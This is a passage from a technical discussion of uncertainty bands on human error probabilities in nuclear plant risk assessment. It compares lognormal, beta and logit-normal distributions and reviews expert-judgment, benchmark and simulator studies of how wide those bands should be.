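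The draft handbook caps stated upper bounds at 0.999, but a lognormal fitted to those bounds still extends above 1. For example, the entry for severe stress has bounds of 0.03 and 0.75. The lognormal through them has a median of 0.15 and an error factor of 5, and about 2.6% of the distribution lies above 1.

### Why admitting more doubt raises the calculated risk

For a given median, a wider lognormal has a higher mean, so the error factor alone can determine whether a plant passes. In the earlier example of a plant that loses its cooling, with a limit of 5 accidents per million years and a median HEP of 0.003, the mean accident frequency is 3.7 per million years for an error factor of 3, 4.8 for 5 and 8.0 for 10. If the regulator compares the mean with the limit, the plant passes with the first two error factors and fails with the third, although the best estimate of the HEP is the same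 and only the analyst's stated uncertainty is larger.

If the HEP might be 0.03, the expected number of accidents is higher than a calculation from the best estimate alone would give, and a decision based on expected harm should take that into account. But a large part of the calculated risk can come from the choice of formula, because the analyst judged nothing beyond the 95th percentile and the lognormal formula supplied everything above it. Values above that percentile account for about 40% of the mean with an error factor of 10, compared with 16% with an error factor of 3.

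This also gives analysts a bad incentive, because whoever claims to know the HEP most precisely gets the lowest risk.

Widening the band while keeping the mean fixed creates a different problem. The 95th percentile rises with the error factor until the error factor reaches about 15, where the percentile is 3.9 times the mean, and then it falls. With an error factor of 100, the 95th percentile is only twice the mean, so an analyst who claims to know almost nothing reports a lower upper bound than one who uses an error factor of 3.

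### Errors that share one uncertain probability

Suppose two technicians, working on different days, must each reopen a valve after a test, and the plant is in danger only if both forget. The analyst uses one HEP for both, *p*, with a median of 0.003 and an error factor of 10. If *p* were known, the two errors would be independent and the chance of both would be *p*². But *p* is uncertain, and if the estimate is too low for one technician, it is too low for the other. PRA analysts call this state-of-knowledge correlation. It differs from the dependence in the WASH-1400 valve example, where forgetting one valve made the same operator more likely to forget the next.

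For a lognormal the size of the effect is easy to work out. If *p* has median *m*, then *p*² is also lognormal, with median *m*² and a log standard deviation of 2*s*. Its mean is therefore *m*² exp(2*s*²). The square of the mean of *p* is only *m*² exp(*s*²). So

mean of *p*² = (mean of *p*)² × exp(*s*²).

The last factor is 1.6 for an error factor of 3, 2.6 for 5 and 7.1 for 10. In the example, the mean of *p* is 0.0080, and the mean probability that both technicians forget is 0.00045. Squaring the mean of *p* would give only 0.000064. For *n* errors that share one probability, the factor is exp(*n*(*n* − 1)*s*²/2), or about 360 for three errors and an error factor of 10.

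In a simulation, the analyst has to draw one value of *p* in each run and use it for both errors. Drawing a separate value for each gives the lower answer with no sign that anything is wrong. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covers this correlation in its guidance on meeting the American PRA standard.

The correction is small when the band is narrow. El-Shanawany, in *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, describes a small model of a reactor shutdown system with two pumps. Each pump fails to start with a mean probability of 0.001 and an error factor of 2, and the model's probability that both fail is one in a million. Accounting for shared uncertainty would raise that by about 19%, which makes no practical difference because other failures dominate the result.

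Two errors can share some or nearly all of an HEP's uncertainty band, depending on what the band represents. If different crews perform the two tasks, the analyst's uncertainty about the typical crew affects both HEPs, while each crew's difference in skill affects only its own. If an error factor of 3 includes an error factor of 2 for differences between people, only the remaining 2.3 is shared, and the correction drops from 1.6 to 1.3. If the same crew performs both tasks, the errors may share nearly all of the band. The handbook's single error factor doesn't distinguish these cases, so the analyst has to decide how much of the band is shared.

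Impossible values of *p*, those above 1, are also a bigger problem here. In the example of the two technicians, almost none of the distribution of *p* lies above 1, but that part accounts for about 9% of the mean of *p*². With a third technician, it would account for about half of the mean of *p*³.

### The beta distribution and other alternatives

SPAR-H avoids probabilities above 1 by using a beta distribution, which covers only the range from 0 to 1. The analyst supplies the mean, and a rule from *Constrained Noninformative Priors* (Atwood, 1994) determines the width.

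Atwood wanted a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes before seeing new data. When nothing is known about a probability, the standard choice is the Jeffreys prior. It treats all values as equally likely on a scale where a given amount of data gives about equally precise estimates everywhere. For failures in a series of trials, that scale is arcsin √*p*, and the prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2.

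The mean of that distribution is 0.5, which Atwood considered ridiculous for reliable equipment. Atwood therefore required the mean of *p* to equal a value *p*₀ chosen by the analyst, and otherwise kept the distribution on the new scale as flat as possible, as measured by its entropy. The resulting distribution is awkward to calculate with, so Atwood replaced it with a beta distribution that has the same mean and variance. Its first parameter, α, comes from a table and is close to 0.5 for small probabilities. The second is α(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀.

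Data from an emergency cooling system at boiling-water reactors show why the prior's mean matters. Seven years of pooled data gave a failure probability of 0.058. When Atwood analyzed each year separately with the Jeffreys prior, every yearly estimate was higher than the pooled one, because a single year had too few data to outweigh a prior with a mean of 0.5. With the constrained prior, the yearly estimates were close to the pooled one.

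The logit-normal distribution, which Kelly and colleagues call logistic-normal, is another option. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), is normally distributed. The argument from multiplying influences supports it at least as well as the lognormal, provided that the influences multiply the odds instead of the probability. The probability then always stays below 1. For example, multiplying the odds of a 0.3 probability by 5 gives a probability of 0.68. For small HEPs, the odds and the probability are nearly equal, so the logit-normal is almost the same as the lognormal.

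The simplest alternative is a truncated lognormal, which drops everything above 1 and rescales the rest. The table compares these distributions for an HEP with a mean of 0.1. The lognormal has an error factor of 10, which gives an *s* of 1.40, and the truncated lognormal and logit-normal use the same *s*.

| Distribution, mean 0.1 | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.0038 | 0.038 | 0.38 |
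| Truncated lognormal | 0.0047 | 0.046 | 0.40 |
| Logit-normal | 0.0057 | 0.054 | 0.36 |
| Beta with Atwood's parameters | 0.00004 | 0.036 | 0.42 |

The 95th percentiles are close, which supports Swain and Guttmann's view for the upper bound. The beta's 5th percentile is about a hundredth of the others, because its density rises without limit as the error probability approaches zero. For a mean of 0.001, its 5th percentile is about 0.000004, far below the handbook's floor of 0.00005. Values this low contribute almost nothing to a mean accident frequency, but it is hard to believe that operators are this reliable.

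The beta's lower end also depends on which definition of entropy is used, and Kelly and colleagues explain that there is no single definition for a continuous quantity. Another common definition leads to something close to an exponential distribution, which has a 5th percentile of about 0.00005 for a mean of 0.001. Because SPAR-H derives the width of its band from the mean, two analysts who start from the same mean get the same band, even if one has years of good records and the other has none.

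Two distributions with nearly equal upper bounds can still give very different corrections when several errors share the same probability. For a mean of 0.001, the beta and a lognormal with an error factor of 10 both have a 95th percentile of about 0.0038. When two errors share the probability, the correction is 3.0 for the beta and 7.1 for the lognormal. When three errors share it, the corrections are about 15 and 360. These results contradict any claim that the distribution's shape makes no material difference, at least for wide bands and repeated errors.

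An analyst can also build the distribution from the causes of the uncertainty. El-Shanawany did this for an operator who must inject nitrogen to keep a reactor shut down. The usual analysis assumed the worst case, in which the operator had 3 hours, and used an HEP of 0.001. El-Shanawany divided the time that might be available into four periods, from 3–6 hours to 18–24 hours, and gave each a probability and its own HEP. The HEPs ranged from 0.00094 down to 0.00047, with a mean of 0.00065. This moved the operator's error from the largest contributor to system failure to the second largest, but a single value of 0.00065 would have had the same effect, because the lower mean caused the change. The formula linking time to error was also illustrative and not based on research on operators. Still, a distribution built this way lets a reviewer see which sources of uncertainty it includes and omits.

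The shape of the distribution also affects how much new evidence changes an estimate. Kelly and colleagues took a pump with a mean failure probability of 0.001 and compared the estimates that different priors would give after 50 attempts to start it. If it failed 25 times, the constrained beta prior would give an updated mean of only 0.05, a tenth of the observed rate, because its upper tail is so thin that it gives almost no weight to values above 0.01. A logit-normal prior has a heavier tail, with a 99.9th percentile of about 0.03, and its updated mean follows the data after more than three failures. Similarly, if crews in a simulator failed far more often than the analyst expected, such a beta prior would keep the updated HEP much too low.

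## What studies of judgment say about the width of the bands

Most of the width of the handbook's bands comes from Swain and Guttmann's judgment of how wrong their estimates might be. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgment on questions with known answers and found that people usually make their intervals too narrow. In a later test for the NRC, reactor instructors judged HEPs. Nobody knew the true values, but the instructors disagreed so much that many of their intervals had to miss those values, whatever they were.

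### How often people's intervals miss

In a typical experiment, participants estimate figures from an almanac. For each one, they give a low value that the true figure has a 1% chance of falling below and a high value that it has a 1% chance of exceeding. Over many questions, 2% of the true figures should fall outside these ranges. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) reviewed these experiments in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found that far more did. In a well-known series by Alpert and Raiffa, about a third of the true figures fell outside the ranges. The share dropped to about a fifth after participants saw how badly they were doing.

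The same error can be applied to the 90% intervals used in HRA if it is expressed as a widening factor. If people's errors are roughly normal, an interval that misses a third of the time has to be about 2.4 times as wide to miss only 2% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, that means raising the error factor to the power 2.4, so an error factor of 3 becomes about 14. For the participants who had received feedback, the widening factor is about 1.8, and an error factor of 3 becomes about 7.

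Almanac questions are a poor guide to how experts do in their own field. In *Expert Estimation of Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations*, Stillwell, Seaver and Schwartz (1982) reviewed evidence on experts and found that how well they did depended on the field. In two studies, weather forecasters' stated chances of rain differed from the observed frequencies by only about 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Bankers and stock analysts often did no better than someone who gives every outcome the same probability, although stock prices are so close to random that there may be little for an expert to know.

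Medical staff were somewhere in between. Nurses and senior nursing students estimated the distributions of familiar quantities such as birth weight, and Stillwell and colleagues considered the results extremely good. With each distribution divided into ten sections, the average error per section was 0.037. Since the average section holds only 0.1 of the distribution, the average error was more than a third of the average amount being estimated.

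Weather forecasters have advantages that HRA analysts lack. They forecast rain constantly, soon find out whether they were right, and their scores can count toward promotion. When they had to predict something other than rain, they did about as well as other experts. An analyst who estimates that an operator will pick the wrong switch once in a thousand tries would need thousands of recorded tries to check that estimate.

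Roger Cooke, a mathematician, later built a check of this kind into real risk studies. Before using experts' intervals for unknown quantities, he asked them questions from their own field to which he had the answers, and gave more weight to the experts whose intervals proved reliable. Many experts did badly and some did well, but experience and reputation were not enough to show who would do well. Swain and Guttmann knew far more about probability than the usual participant in an experiment and may have been among the good ones, but their handbook includes no such test of their judgment.

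### Stretching the ranges in WASH-1400

The risk analyst George Apostolakis proposed a correction for WASH-1400. He suggested reading the ends of its ranges as 20th and 80th percentiles, so that a range holds 60% of the distribution instead of 90%. The 80th percentile of a normal distribution is only 0.84 standard deviations above the middle, compared with 1.645 for the 95th. The true 95th percentile is therefore 1.645/0.84, or about 1.95, times as far from the median on a log scale as the stated one, and

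corrected EF = (stated EF)^1.95.

An error factor of 3 becomes about 8.6, 5 becomes about 23, and 10 becomes about 90. The stretch of 1.95 lies between the two from Alpert and Raiffa's experiments and is smaller than the one implied by Britton and colleagues' warning about experts who give the 25th and 75th percentiles by mistake.

A wider band can change a decision. In the earlier example of the plant that loses its cooling, raising the error factor from 3 to 8.6 raises the mean accident frequency from 3.7 to 7.0 per million years, so the plant no longer meets the safety criterion.

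There are good objections to the proposal. For equipment, the WASH-1400 analysts fitted their ranges to recorded failure rates, whereas participants in the experiments simply name percentiles from memory. The correction also stretches every range equally, whether it came from hundreds of recorded failures or from somebody's impression.

The results can also be absurd when the original band is already wide. An error factor of 90 makes the top of the band about 8,000 times the bottom. If the median HEP is 0.003, the mean is 0.13, so the risk calculation uses a rate of about one error in eight tries for an operator whose central estimate is three in a thousand. The lognormal's long tail is partly responsible, but the result also suggests that analysts sometimes chose an error factor of 10 because they knew very little, and that those bands did not need widening again.

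The objection about recorded data doesn't apply to the handbook, because Swain and Guttmann had so little of it to use. The case for a correction is therefore stronger for human errors than for the pumps and valves in WASH-1400. It is strongest for the bands with an error factor of 3, because they imply the most knowledge.

### Nineteen instructors judge 35 tasks

Comer, Seaver and colleagues ran the NRC's test and reported it in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (1984). Their judges were 19 certified instructors for boiling-water reactors, who averaged about 11 years' experience as instructors or operators. The researchers preferred instructors because they had watched many different operators deal with simulated accidents.

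The instructors judged 15 tasks that involved whole plant systems and 20 simpler ones that involved single components, controls or displays. In one of the system tasks, the plant has lost its outside power and two of its cooling systems. The operator has 10 minutes to reduce the reactor's pressure by hand so that low-pressure pumps can cool the core. The instructors had to judge how likely the operator was to fail.

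The instructors estimated the HEP for each task and gave a lower and an upper bound. Comer and colleagues wanted the bounds to show how far the HEP might vary between very adverse and very good conditions. They discarded any estimate more than two standard deviations from the mean on a log scale and averaged the logarithms of the rest.

Estimates for the cooling question ranged from one in ten million to one in ten. The instructor with the lowest estimate gave bounds of one in ten million and two in ten million, an error factor of about 1.4. The group's combined estimate was seven in ten thousand.

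The instructors disagreed more on that task than on most, but they were not close to agreement on the others either. Comer and colleagues give 95% confidence limits for each combined estimate, and the spread between individual instructors can be calculated from these limits. The median spread is equivalent to an error factor of about 100 for the system tasks and about 35 for the component tasks. It is about 6 even for the tasks on which the instructors agreed best. These figures exclude the discarded estimates, so the full spread was wider.

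| Quantity | Typical error factor |
|---|---|
| Handbook's bounds, component tasks | 3 |
| Instructors' combined bounds, component tasks | 7 |
| Spread between instructors, component tasks | 35 |
| Spread between instructors, system tasks | 100 |

Carelessness does not explain the disagreement among the instructors, because each had a fairly stable view of which errors were likely. Before giving any numbers, they had compared the tasks two at a time and marked the more likely error. Someone who marks at random soon produces a circle, in which A is more likely than B, B than C, and C than A. The instructors rarely did this. On a scale where 1 means no circles and 0 means as many as possible, they averaged 0.89 for the system tasks and 0.86 for the others.

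Comer and colleagues measured the agreement between instructors with a coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.39 for the direct estimates of the system tasks and 0.42 for the component tasks. They considered these values adequate because both were highly statistically significant. But significance here only rules out a complete lack of agreement. The coefficients imply an average correlation of less than 0.4 between two instructors' rankings.

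### Bounds that cannot all be right

The instructors' combined bounds were wider than the handbook's on at least 15 of the 20 component tasks. Comer and colleagues saw this as a good sign, because experts tend to make their bounds too narrow. The handbook's estimates fell inside the instructors' bounds on 17 of the 20 tasks and above them on the other three. That is about the coverage expected of 90% intervals if the handbook is right, but Comer and colleagues acknowledged that they could not test either set of estimates against actual error rates.

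The instructors' bands also varied little in width from task to task. Their upper bound was typically 50 times the lower on tasks where the handbook's ratio is about 10, and 40 times the lower on the five tasks where the handbook's ratio is 100. The instructors did not share Swain and Guttmann's view that some errors are much harder to estimate than others. Comer and colleagues suspected that some instructors had set their bounds by multiplying and dividing every estimate by the same number, but could not tell from the data.

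The individual bounds allow a stricter test that can be done without knowing the true values. If two intervals for the same probability don't overlap, at least one of them misses the true value. More generally, the share of intervals that contain the true value cannot be higher than the largest share that overlap at any single value.

For the cooling task, the value shared by the most intervals is 0.001, which lies inside 12 of the 19, counting those that only just reach it. At least seven of the 19 instructors' intervals therefore miss the true HEP, whatever it is. For each of the next four tasks on the list, no value lies inside more than 12 intervals either. Over these five tasks the instructors gave 95 intervals, and at most 58 of them, or 61%, can contain the true value. The actual share may be lower, since only nine of the 19 intervals for the cooling task contain the group's own estimate.

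The wording of the question partly excuses the instructors. They had to say how much the HEP would vary with conditions (variability, in the terms used for the handbook's bands), not how unsure they were of its value (state-of-knowledge uncertainty). An instructor could judge the variation correctly and still be wrong about the typical value. But an HEP for typical conditions ought to lie between the values for very good and very bad conditions.

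Another excuse is haste. The schedule allowed about 30 minutes for the direct estimates, which required three numbers for each of 35 tasks, or one number every 17 seconds. Twelve of the 19 instructors disagreed, at least slightly, that their bounds were easy to estimate, and eight disagreed that they were accurate.

### What averaging and ranking can fix

A risk assessment would not normally rely on a single instructor. Comer and colleagues recommend at least six judges for direct estimates. If the judges' errors are independent, averaging six estimates reduces a spread equivalent to an error factor of 100 to about 7, and averaging 19 reduces it to about 3.

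But averaging does not remove an error that the judges share. All 19 instructors worked for General Physics, one of the two companies that ran the study, and all had the same type of certificate. If their courses had given them the same mistaken idea of how often operators forget a step, the average would be just as mistaken. Two years earlier, Stillwell and colleagues had cited evidence that a group improves more on its members' individual judgments when their opinions are more diverse. A group that also included operators, maintenance staff and human factors engineers would probably have disagreed even more and produced a better average.

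Paired comparisons don't require the instructors to name small probabilities. The instructors agreed better on them, with coefficients of 0.54 and 0.57, and considered them more accurate. However, comparisons only place the tasks in order along a scale. To convert positions on that scale into probabilities, the analyst needs "anchors", which are tasks whose HEPs are known from another source.

The choice of anchors strongly affected the estimates. For one component task, the comparisons gave an HEP of 0.00006 when the values for two anchor tasks came from the instructors' direct estimates, and 0.002 when the values for the same two tasks came from the handbook. The estimates differed more than thirtyfold even though the judgments of which errors are likelier were unchanged. With four anchors, the two results were 0.0002 and 0.0006. Comer and colleagues therefore advise using more than two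 anchors.

Experience with operators can be good evidence that one error is more common than another but weak evidence of the probability of either error, which a PRA needs.

### Analysts given the same problem

The instructors estimated each HEP as a whole, without tables, whereas an analyst using the handbook builds each one from table entries. If the tables mostly determine the estimate, analysts who use them should arrive at similar answers.

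Brune, Weinstein and Fitzwater reported a test of this in 1983, using the 29 specialists who tried out the draft handbook. The specialists' answers to the same problem could differ by several orders of magnitude.

The range between the lowest and highest answers exaggerates typical disagreement because it depends on the two most extreme analysts. If the answers are roughly lognormal, the range can be converted to an error factor. With 29 analysts, a thousandfold range corresponds to an error factor of about 16, and a 100,000-fold range to about 100. Both are far larger than the error factor of 3 that the handbook gives for most routine tasks.

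The European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, organized another comparison later in the 1980s, which Poucet described. Fifteen teams from eleven countries analyzed the same two cases, a routine test and maintenance procedure and the operators' response to a plant disturbance. Their estimates also differed widely, and teams using the same method still disagreed. With 15 teams, even a hundredfold range between the lowest and highest estimates corresponds to an error factor of about 9.

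Defenders of the handbook can reply that much of this disagreement comes from analysts choosing different entries and adjustments. A band on a table entry covers doubt about that entry and was never meant to cover those choices. For example, three analysts might all start from the same entry for picking the wrong control, 0.003 with an error factor of 3. The first uses it unchanged. The second assumes that a colleague is watching and will miss the mistake one time in ten, which lowers the result to 0.0003. The third thinks the crew will be under moderately high stress and reacting to changing indications, and multiplies by 5 to get 0.015. The highest answer is 50 times the lowest, although nobody disputes the entry.

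This defense is sound, so disagreement between analysts cannot by itself show that the error factors in the tables are too small. But modeling choices don't explain all of the disagreement. The instructors in the NRC's test did not break their tasks into steps, and they still disagreed by more than the handbook's bands allow. Some may have pictured a better-run plant than others did, but their bounds were supposed to cover that difference.

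The defense does little to help someone deciding whether a plant is safe enough, who receives one final HEP from one team and would have received a different one from another team. If the band around that HEP comes only from the bands in the tables, it leaves out what is probably the largest source of uncertainty. Suppose the table entries contribute an error factor of 3 and the differences between analysts contribute 10. If the two are independent, the combined error factor is about 13. Halving the uncertainty in the table entries, on a log scale, would lower that only to about 11.

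A second team can reveal the effect of the analyst's choices by analyzing the most important actions without seeing the first team's work. If one team estimates 0.001 and the other 0.01, the difference suggests a spread between teams with an error factor of about 15. Two estimates are too few to measure the spread accurately, but they are enough to show that an error factor of 3 is not believable for that action. Close agreement is less informative, since two teams that learned the same method on the same course can make the same mistake.

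## What recorded and simulated errors say about the width of the bands

Two teams can agree on an HEP and both be wrong, so the bands also need to be tested against observed errors. Such tests are rare. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Employment of Empirical Data and Bayesian Methods in Human Reliability Analysis* (2007) explains that the events in a PRA hardly ever happen, so operating records contain few cases of people dealing with them. In the best-known test, more than a quarter of the estimates missed the recorded error rate by more than a factor of 10. It is much less clear whether the handbook's tables caused these misses.

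### Kirwan's test of three methods

Barry Kirwan published that test in 1997. He took 30 tasks from CORE-DATA, a database of human error rates, and asked 30 analysts to estimate the probability of error in each. Ten analysts used THERP and ten used HEART, in which the analyst picks one of nine general types of task and adjusts its error probability for the conditions. The other ten used JHEDI (Justification of Human Error Data Information), which was also common in the British nuclear industry.

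*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes the design of Kirwan's study. Kirwan chose analysts experienced in their method and gave them two days. The recorded error rates for 29 of the 30 tasks came from plant operation or simulator studies, and the rate for the remaining task was an expert's judgment.

On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the recorded rate. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors*, a hospital study that used HEART, reports that this share ranged from 60% to 87%. The estimates of 23 of the 30 analysts showed a statistically significant correlation with the recorded rates.

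Boring and colleagues take the 72% as a sign of high precision. That is fair if the analyst only has to separate likely errors from unlikely ones, but a factor of 10 in either direction is a wide margin. If the true HEPs of a set of tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.0001 and 1, someone who answers 0.01 every time will be within a factor of 10 for half of them.

The 72% can also measure coverage. If Kirwan's analysts had put an error factor of 10, the top of the usual range, around every answer, 72% of the bands would have contained the recorded rate, instead of the intended 90%.

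### The error factor that would have been wide enough

To find the error factor that would have given 90% coverage, assume that the estimates are right on average and that their errors are lognormal. The share of estimates within a factor *k* of the truth is then

share = 2Φ(ln *k* / *s*) − 1.

With *k* = 10 and a share of 0.72, ln *k* / *s* is 1.08, so *s* is 2.13 and the error factor is exp(1.645 × 2.13), or about 33. By the same formula, about 39% of the estimates would be within a factor of 3 of the recorded rate, so bands with an error factor of 3 would have excluded the recorded rate for most of the estimates.

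The error factor is sensitive to the share. It is about 90 at the lowest share, 60%, and about 12 at the highest, 87%. A factor of 12 is still above the usual range.

The first assumption is doubtful because JHEDI's estimates were more conservative than the others. If the estimates were three times too high on average, an error factor of about 19 around the corrected values would explain the 72%. The recorded rates are also uncertain, which may account for some of the misses. But even if the recorded rates had an error factor of 5, the estimates would still have an error factor of about 23.

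The test measures how far estimates fall from known rates, but an analyst needs to know how far the unknown rate may be from an estimate. When estimates are this noisy, the very low ones are more likely to be too low than too high, because they often result from underestimating a task's rate. A symmetric band around an estimate of 0.0001 would therefore leave too little room above it.

In the earlier example of a plant that loses its cooling, an error factor of 33 would raise the mean accident frequency from 3.7 to about 29 per million years. Much of that increase comes from the assumed tail. Kirwan's results are good evidence that the bands need to be wider, but the 72% figure gives no information about the shape of the distribution beyond a factor of 10.

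Kirwan's tasks were also relatively easy to assess. Most were maintenance tasks that people do by habit or by following rules, and he left out tasks that require reasoning through an unfamiliar problem. Estimates for operators diagnosing an accident could well be worse.

The analysts also could not tell how accurate they had been. Boring and colleagues report an overlap of only 23% between the analysts' actual accuracy and their own assessment of it, with overconfidence and underconfidence equally common. An analyst who feels sure of an HEP therefore has little reason to give it a narrower band.

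### A simulated factory and Army aircraft

Two smaller tests seem more favorable. In 1992, Zimolong published an experiment in which 48 people ran a simulated factory and had to stop machines for maintenance before the tools wore out. Zimolong varied their motivation, workload and the amount of information they had to handle, which gave 12 combinations of conditions.

The overall error rate was 0.029. THERP gave 0.016 or 0.024, depending on the adjustment for conditions. SLIM (Success Likelihood Index Methodology), in which judges rate the influences on performance, gave 0.037. All three estimates are within a factor of 2 of the observed rate, so an error factor of 3 would have been more than enough.

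However, an average over 12 conditions is easier to predict than the rate in any one of them. Judges ranked the conditions by difficulty, but their order had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with the real one. They expected workload to matter most, though motivation and information mattered more. THERP could not distinguish the 12 conditions. Boring and colleagues point out that the judges were not experts, and that some "errors" may have been deliberate, since participants had a reason to finish a part before stopping the machine.

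In a 2005 paper, Maguire applied HEART to landing, hovering and transit flight, and compared the estimates with US Army accident records. The estimates were within a factor of 10 of the recorded rates, which is consistent with an error factor of 10 but does not show that 3 would be enough. The recorded rates were also adjusted because crews tend not to report harmless errors. If crews report only one error in ten, the true rate is ten times the reported rate, and even if they report one in three it is three times as high, so uncertainty about reporting can be as large as the error factor being tested.

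### How much a few recorded errors can settle

Testing the handbook against plant records is difficult because most tasks have few recorded errors. In papers published in 2013 and 2016, Preischl and Hellmich used records from German nuclear plants to estimate HEPs.

The width of the resulting interval depends almost entirely on the number of errors. One error in 500 opportunities and one in 50,000 give very different HEPs but the same error factor. The table shows the error factor due to sampling uncertainty alone, using the Jeffreys prior and assuming that errors are rare.

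| Errors recorded | Error factor of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.7 |

With one recorded error, the interval from the records is wider than the handbook's usual band, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the band is right. If the handbook gives an error factor of 3, the two ranges overlap unless their medians differ by more than a factor of about 14. A useful test of an error factor of 3 needs roughly ten recorded errors on each of many tasks.

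The choice of tasks can also bias the result. Suppose a plant has 100 tasks, each with an HEP of 0.001, and staff have done each one 100 times. About ten of the tasks will have at least one error. If an analyst starts from the recorded errors and then looks up how many times those tasks were done, only those ten tasks enter the data, each with an apparent rate of 0.01 or more. The handbook's HEPs would then look ten times too low even if they were all correct. To avoid this, the analyst has to choose the tasks before looking at the errors.

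### Crews in simulated accidents

In a simulator, researchers can choose the task, set the conditions and count every attempt. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) describes two large simulator studies, the International HRA Empirical Study and the US HRA Empirical Study. In both, HRA teams predicted how operating crews would perform in simulated accidents, and researchers compared the predictions with what the crews did.

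Fourteen crews took part in the international study at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. In one group of scenarios, the plant loses all the water supply to its steam generators, which normally carry heat away from the reactor. If the crew cannot restore the supply, they must cool the reactor directly by injecting water and releasing it through relief valves. In another scenario, a relief valve stays partly open after the crew tries to close it, and they have five minutes to shut a second valve behind it. The indicator showed the relief valve as open for half of the crews and closed for the other half.

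This is a good way to test whether a misleading indicator matters. If all seven crews with the misleading indicator failed and all seven without it succeeded, nobody would attribute the difference to chance. With the Jeffreys prior, the HEP would probably be above 0.77 with the misleading indicator and below 0.23 without it. But the seven successes would be compatible with an HEP anywhere between a few in ten thousand and 0.23, so they would hardly help us decide whether a prediction of 0.003 should have an error factor of 3 or 10.

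Using all 14 crews does not help much. If none of them fails, the 90% interval for the HEP runs from about 0.00014 to 0.13. If the true HEP were 0.03, none of the 14 crews would fail 65% of the time.

A small group of crews can refute a low estimate, however. Two failures among the 14 crews would be strong evidence against a stated upper bound of 0.01, because an HEP of 0.01 would produce two or more failures less than 1% of the time. These studies can show that predictions for difficult actions are far too low, but they cannot confirm the low HEPs that make up most of the handbook.

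Harder scenarios produce more failures, but Boring and colleagues warn that researchers who combine many difficult conditions to provoke an error may be studying one that would rarely happen in a real plant.

The US study used a simulator at an American plant, with even fewer crews for some of its data. Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021), in *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability in simulator data*, reanalyzed observations of four crews from the US study. When none of the four crews failed, the error factor was about 100. One of the four failed in one situation and three of the four in another, although both situations had the same ratings for time pressure, stress, complexity and quality of procedures. The difference could be chance, since four failures spread at random over the eight attempts would split at least that unevenly about half the time, but it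 might also mean that the ratings miss something important.

Greco and colleagues note that crews facing the same accident in the two simulator studies differed in how fast they worked through their procedures, and sometimes in which procedures they followed.

### Why pooled results give narrow bands

Two ongoing programs, SACADA and HuREX, collect results from training simulators, so analysts will have hundreds of runs for some types of task. Analysts usually group runs that have the same task type and conditions, add up the failures, and treat the group as having one HEP. The uncertainty band then narrows steadily as runs accumulate.

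Greco and colleagues object that such a group mixes different tasks and crews. In a made-up example, the group is "understanding the situation when one indicator conflicts with the others". In 50 runs the crew has to recognize a ruptured steam generator tube, and three crews fail. In another 50 it has to recognize a small leak of cooling water, and seven fail. Pooling the runs gives both tasks an HEP of 0.1, from ten failures in 100 runs. Plants also differ in their alarm displays and procedures.

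Their alternative has three levels. Each task in the group has its own error probability, *p*, drawn from a lognormal distribution. Each crew has its own error probability for that task, drawn from another lognormal centered on *p*. The crew then fails with that probability. As in the earlier split of the handbook's bands, the squares of the two *s* values add up to the square of the combined *s*.

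The model treats the median and spread of the combined distribution as unknown. It starts with broad priors that cover error factors from about 1.2 to 720, then updates them with the recorded failures to produce a distribution for the error probability of a new crew on a new task in the same group. The width of this distribution includes both variability and the uncertainty left by limited data.

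Greco and colleagues tested the model on artificial data whose true distribution they knew. The error probabilities had a median of 0.05 and an error factor of 2 in one case, and a median of 0.005 and an error factor of 3 in the other. The table gives the error factors they obtained and the share of the true distribution inside each of their 90% bands.

| True median and error factor | Runs | Pooled error factor | Share inside pooled band | Model's error factor | Share inside model's band |
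|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, EF 2 | 200 | 1.6 | 74% | 6.4 | 99% |
| 0.05, EF 2 | 500 | 1.4 | 53% | 4.5 | 99% |
| 0.05, EF 2 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 36% | 3.6 | 99% |
| 0.005, EF 3 | 200 | 3.1 | 89% | 10 | over 99% |
| 0.005, EF 3 | 500 | 2.5 | 84% | 7.2 | 98% |
| 0.005, EF 3 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 55% | 6.1 | 98% |

The pooled band's coverage gets worse as the data increase. With 1,000 runs, the band is narrow around the average error probability, but most crews and tasks differ from the average. With 200 runs and only two failures, the band looks adequate only because sampling uncertainty happens to make it about as wide as the real differences among crews and tasks.

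Pooling also makes the estimate slow to respond to evidence from a particular plant, because the pooled prior gives little probability to HEPs far from the average. Greco and colleagues took 200 artificial runs, in which 5.5% of the crews failed, and then supposed that two of ten crews at one plant failed the same type of task. The updated HEP for that plant is about 0.06 with the pooled prior and 0.093 with their model.

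The same contrast appears in real data. Crews failed in 40 of 830 HuREX runs where one operator had to direct another to operate equipment. Pooling gives a 90% range of 0.036 to 0.064, an error factor of 1.3, while the model gives 0.008 to 0.11, an error factor of 3.7. For a procedural task with one failure in 253 runs, the error factor is 4.5 with pooling and 16 with the model.

The pooled band is wrong for a PRA, which needs the HEP for one task at one plant, but it is not wrong for every purpose. For example, an analyst who wants to know how much a clearer display helps the average crew can compare the pooled averages for the two displays.

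An attempt to be cautious can make the band too narrow. No crew failed in 30 HuREX runs of a diagnosis task, so the original analysts added one imaginary failure to keep the HEP from being too low. In the pooled analysis by Greco and colleagues, this raises the mean from 0.017 to 0.048 but cuts the error factor from 18 to 4.5. The calculation treats the imaginary failure as a real observation, which makes the HEP look more certain than it is.

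### Why single runs cannot measure the spread

The model's bands are safer than the pooled ones, but there is little reason to trust their exact width. In the numerical tests, each crew attempts each task once, which Greco and colleagues describe as the smallest possible amount of information on variability. The situation is worse for the artificial data.

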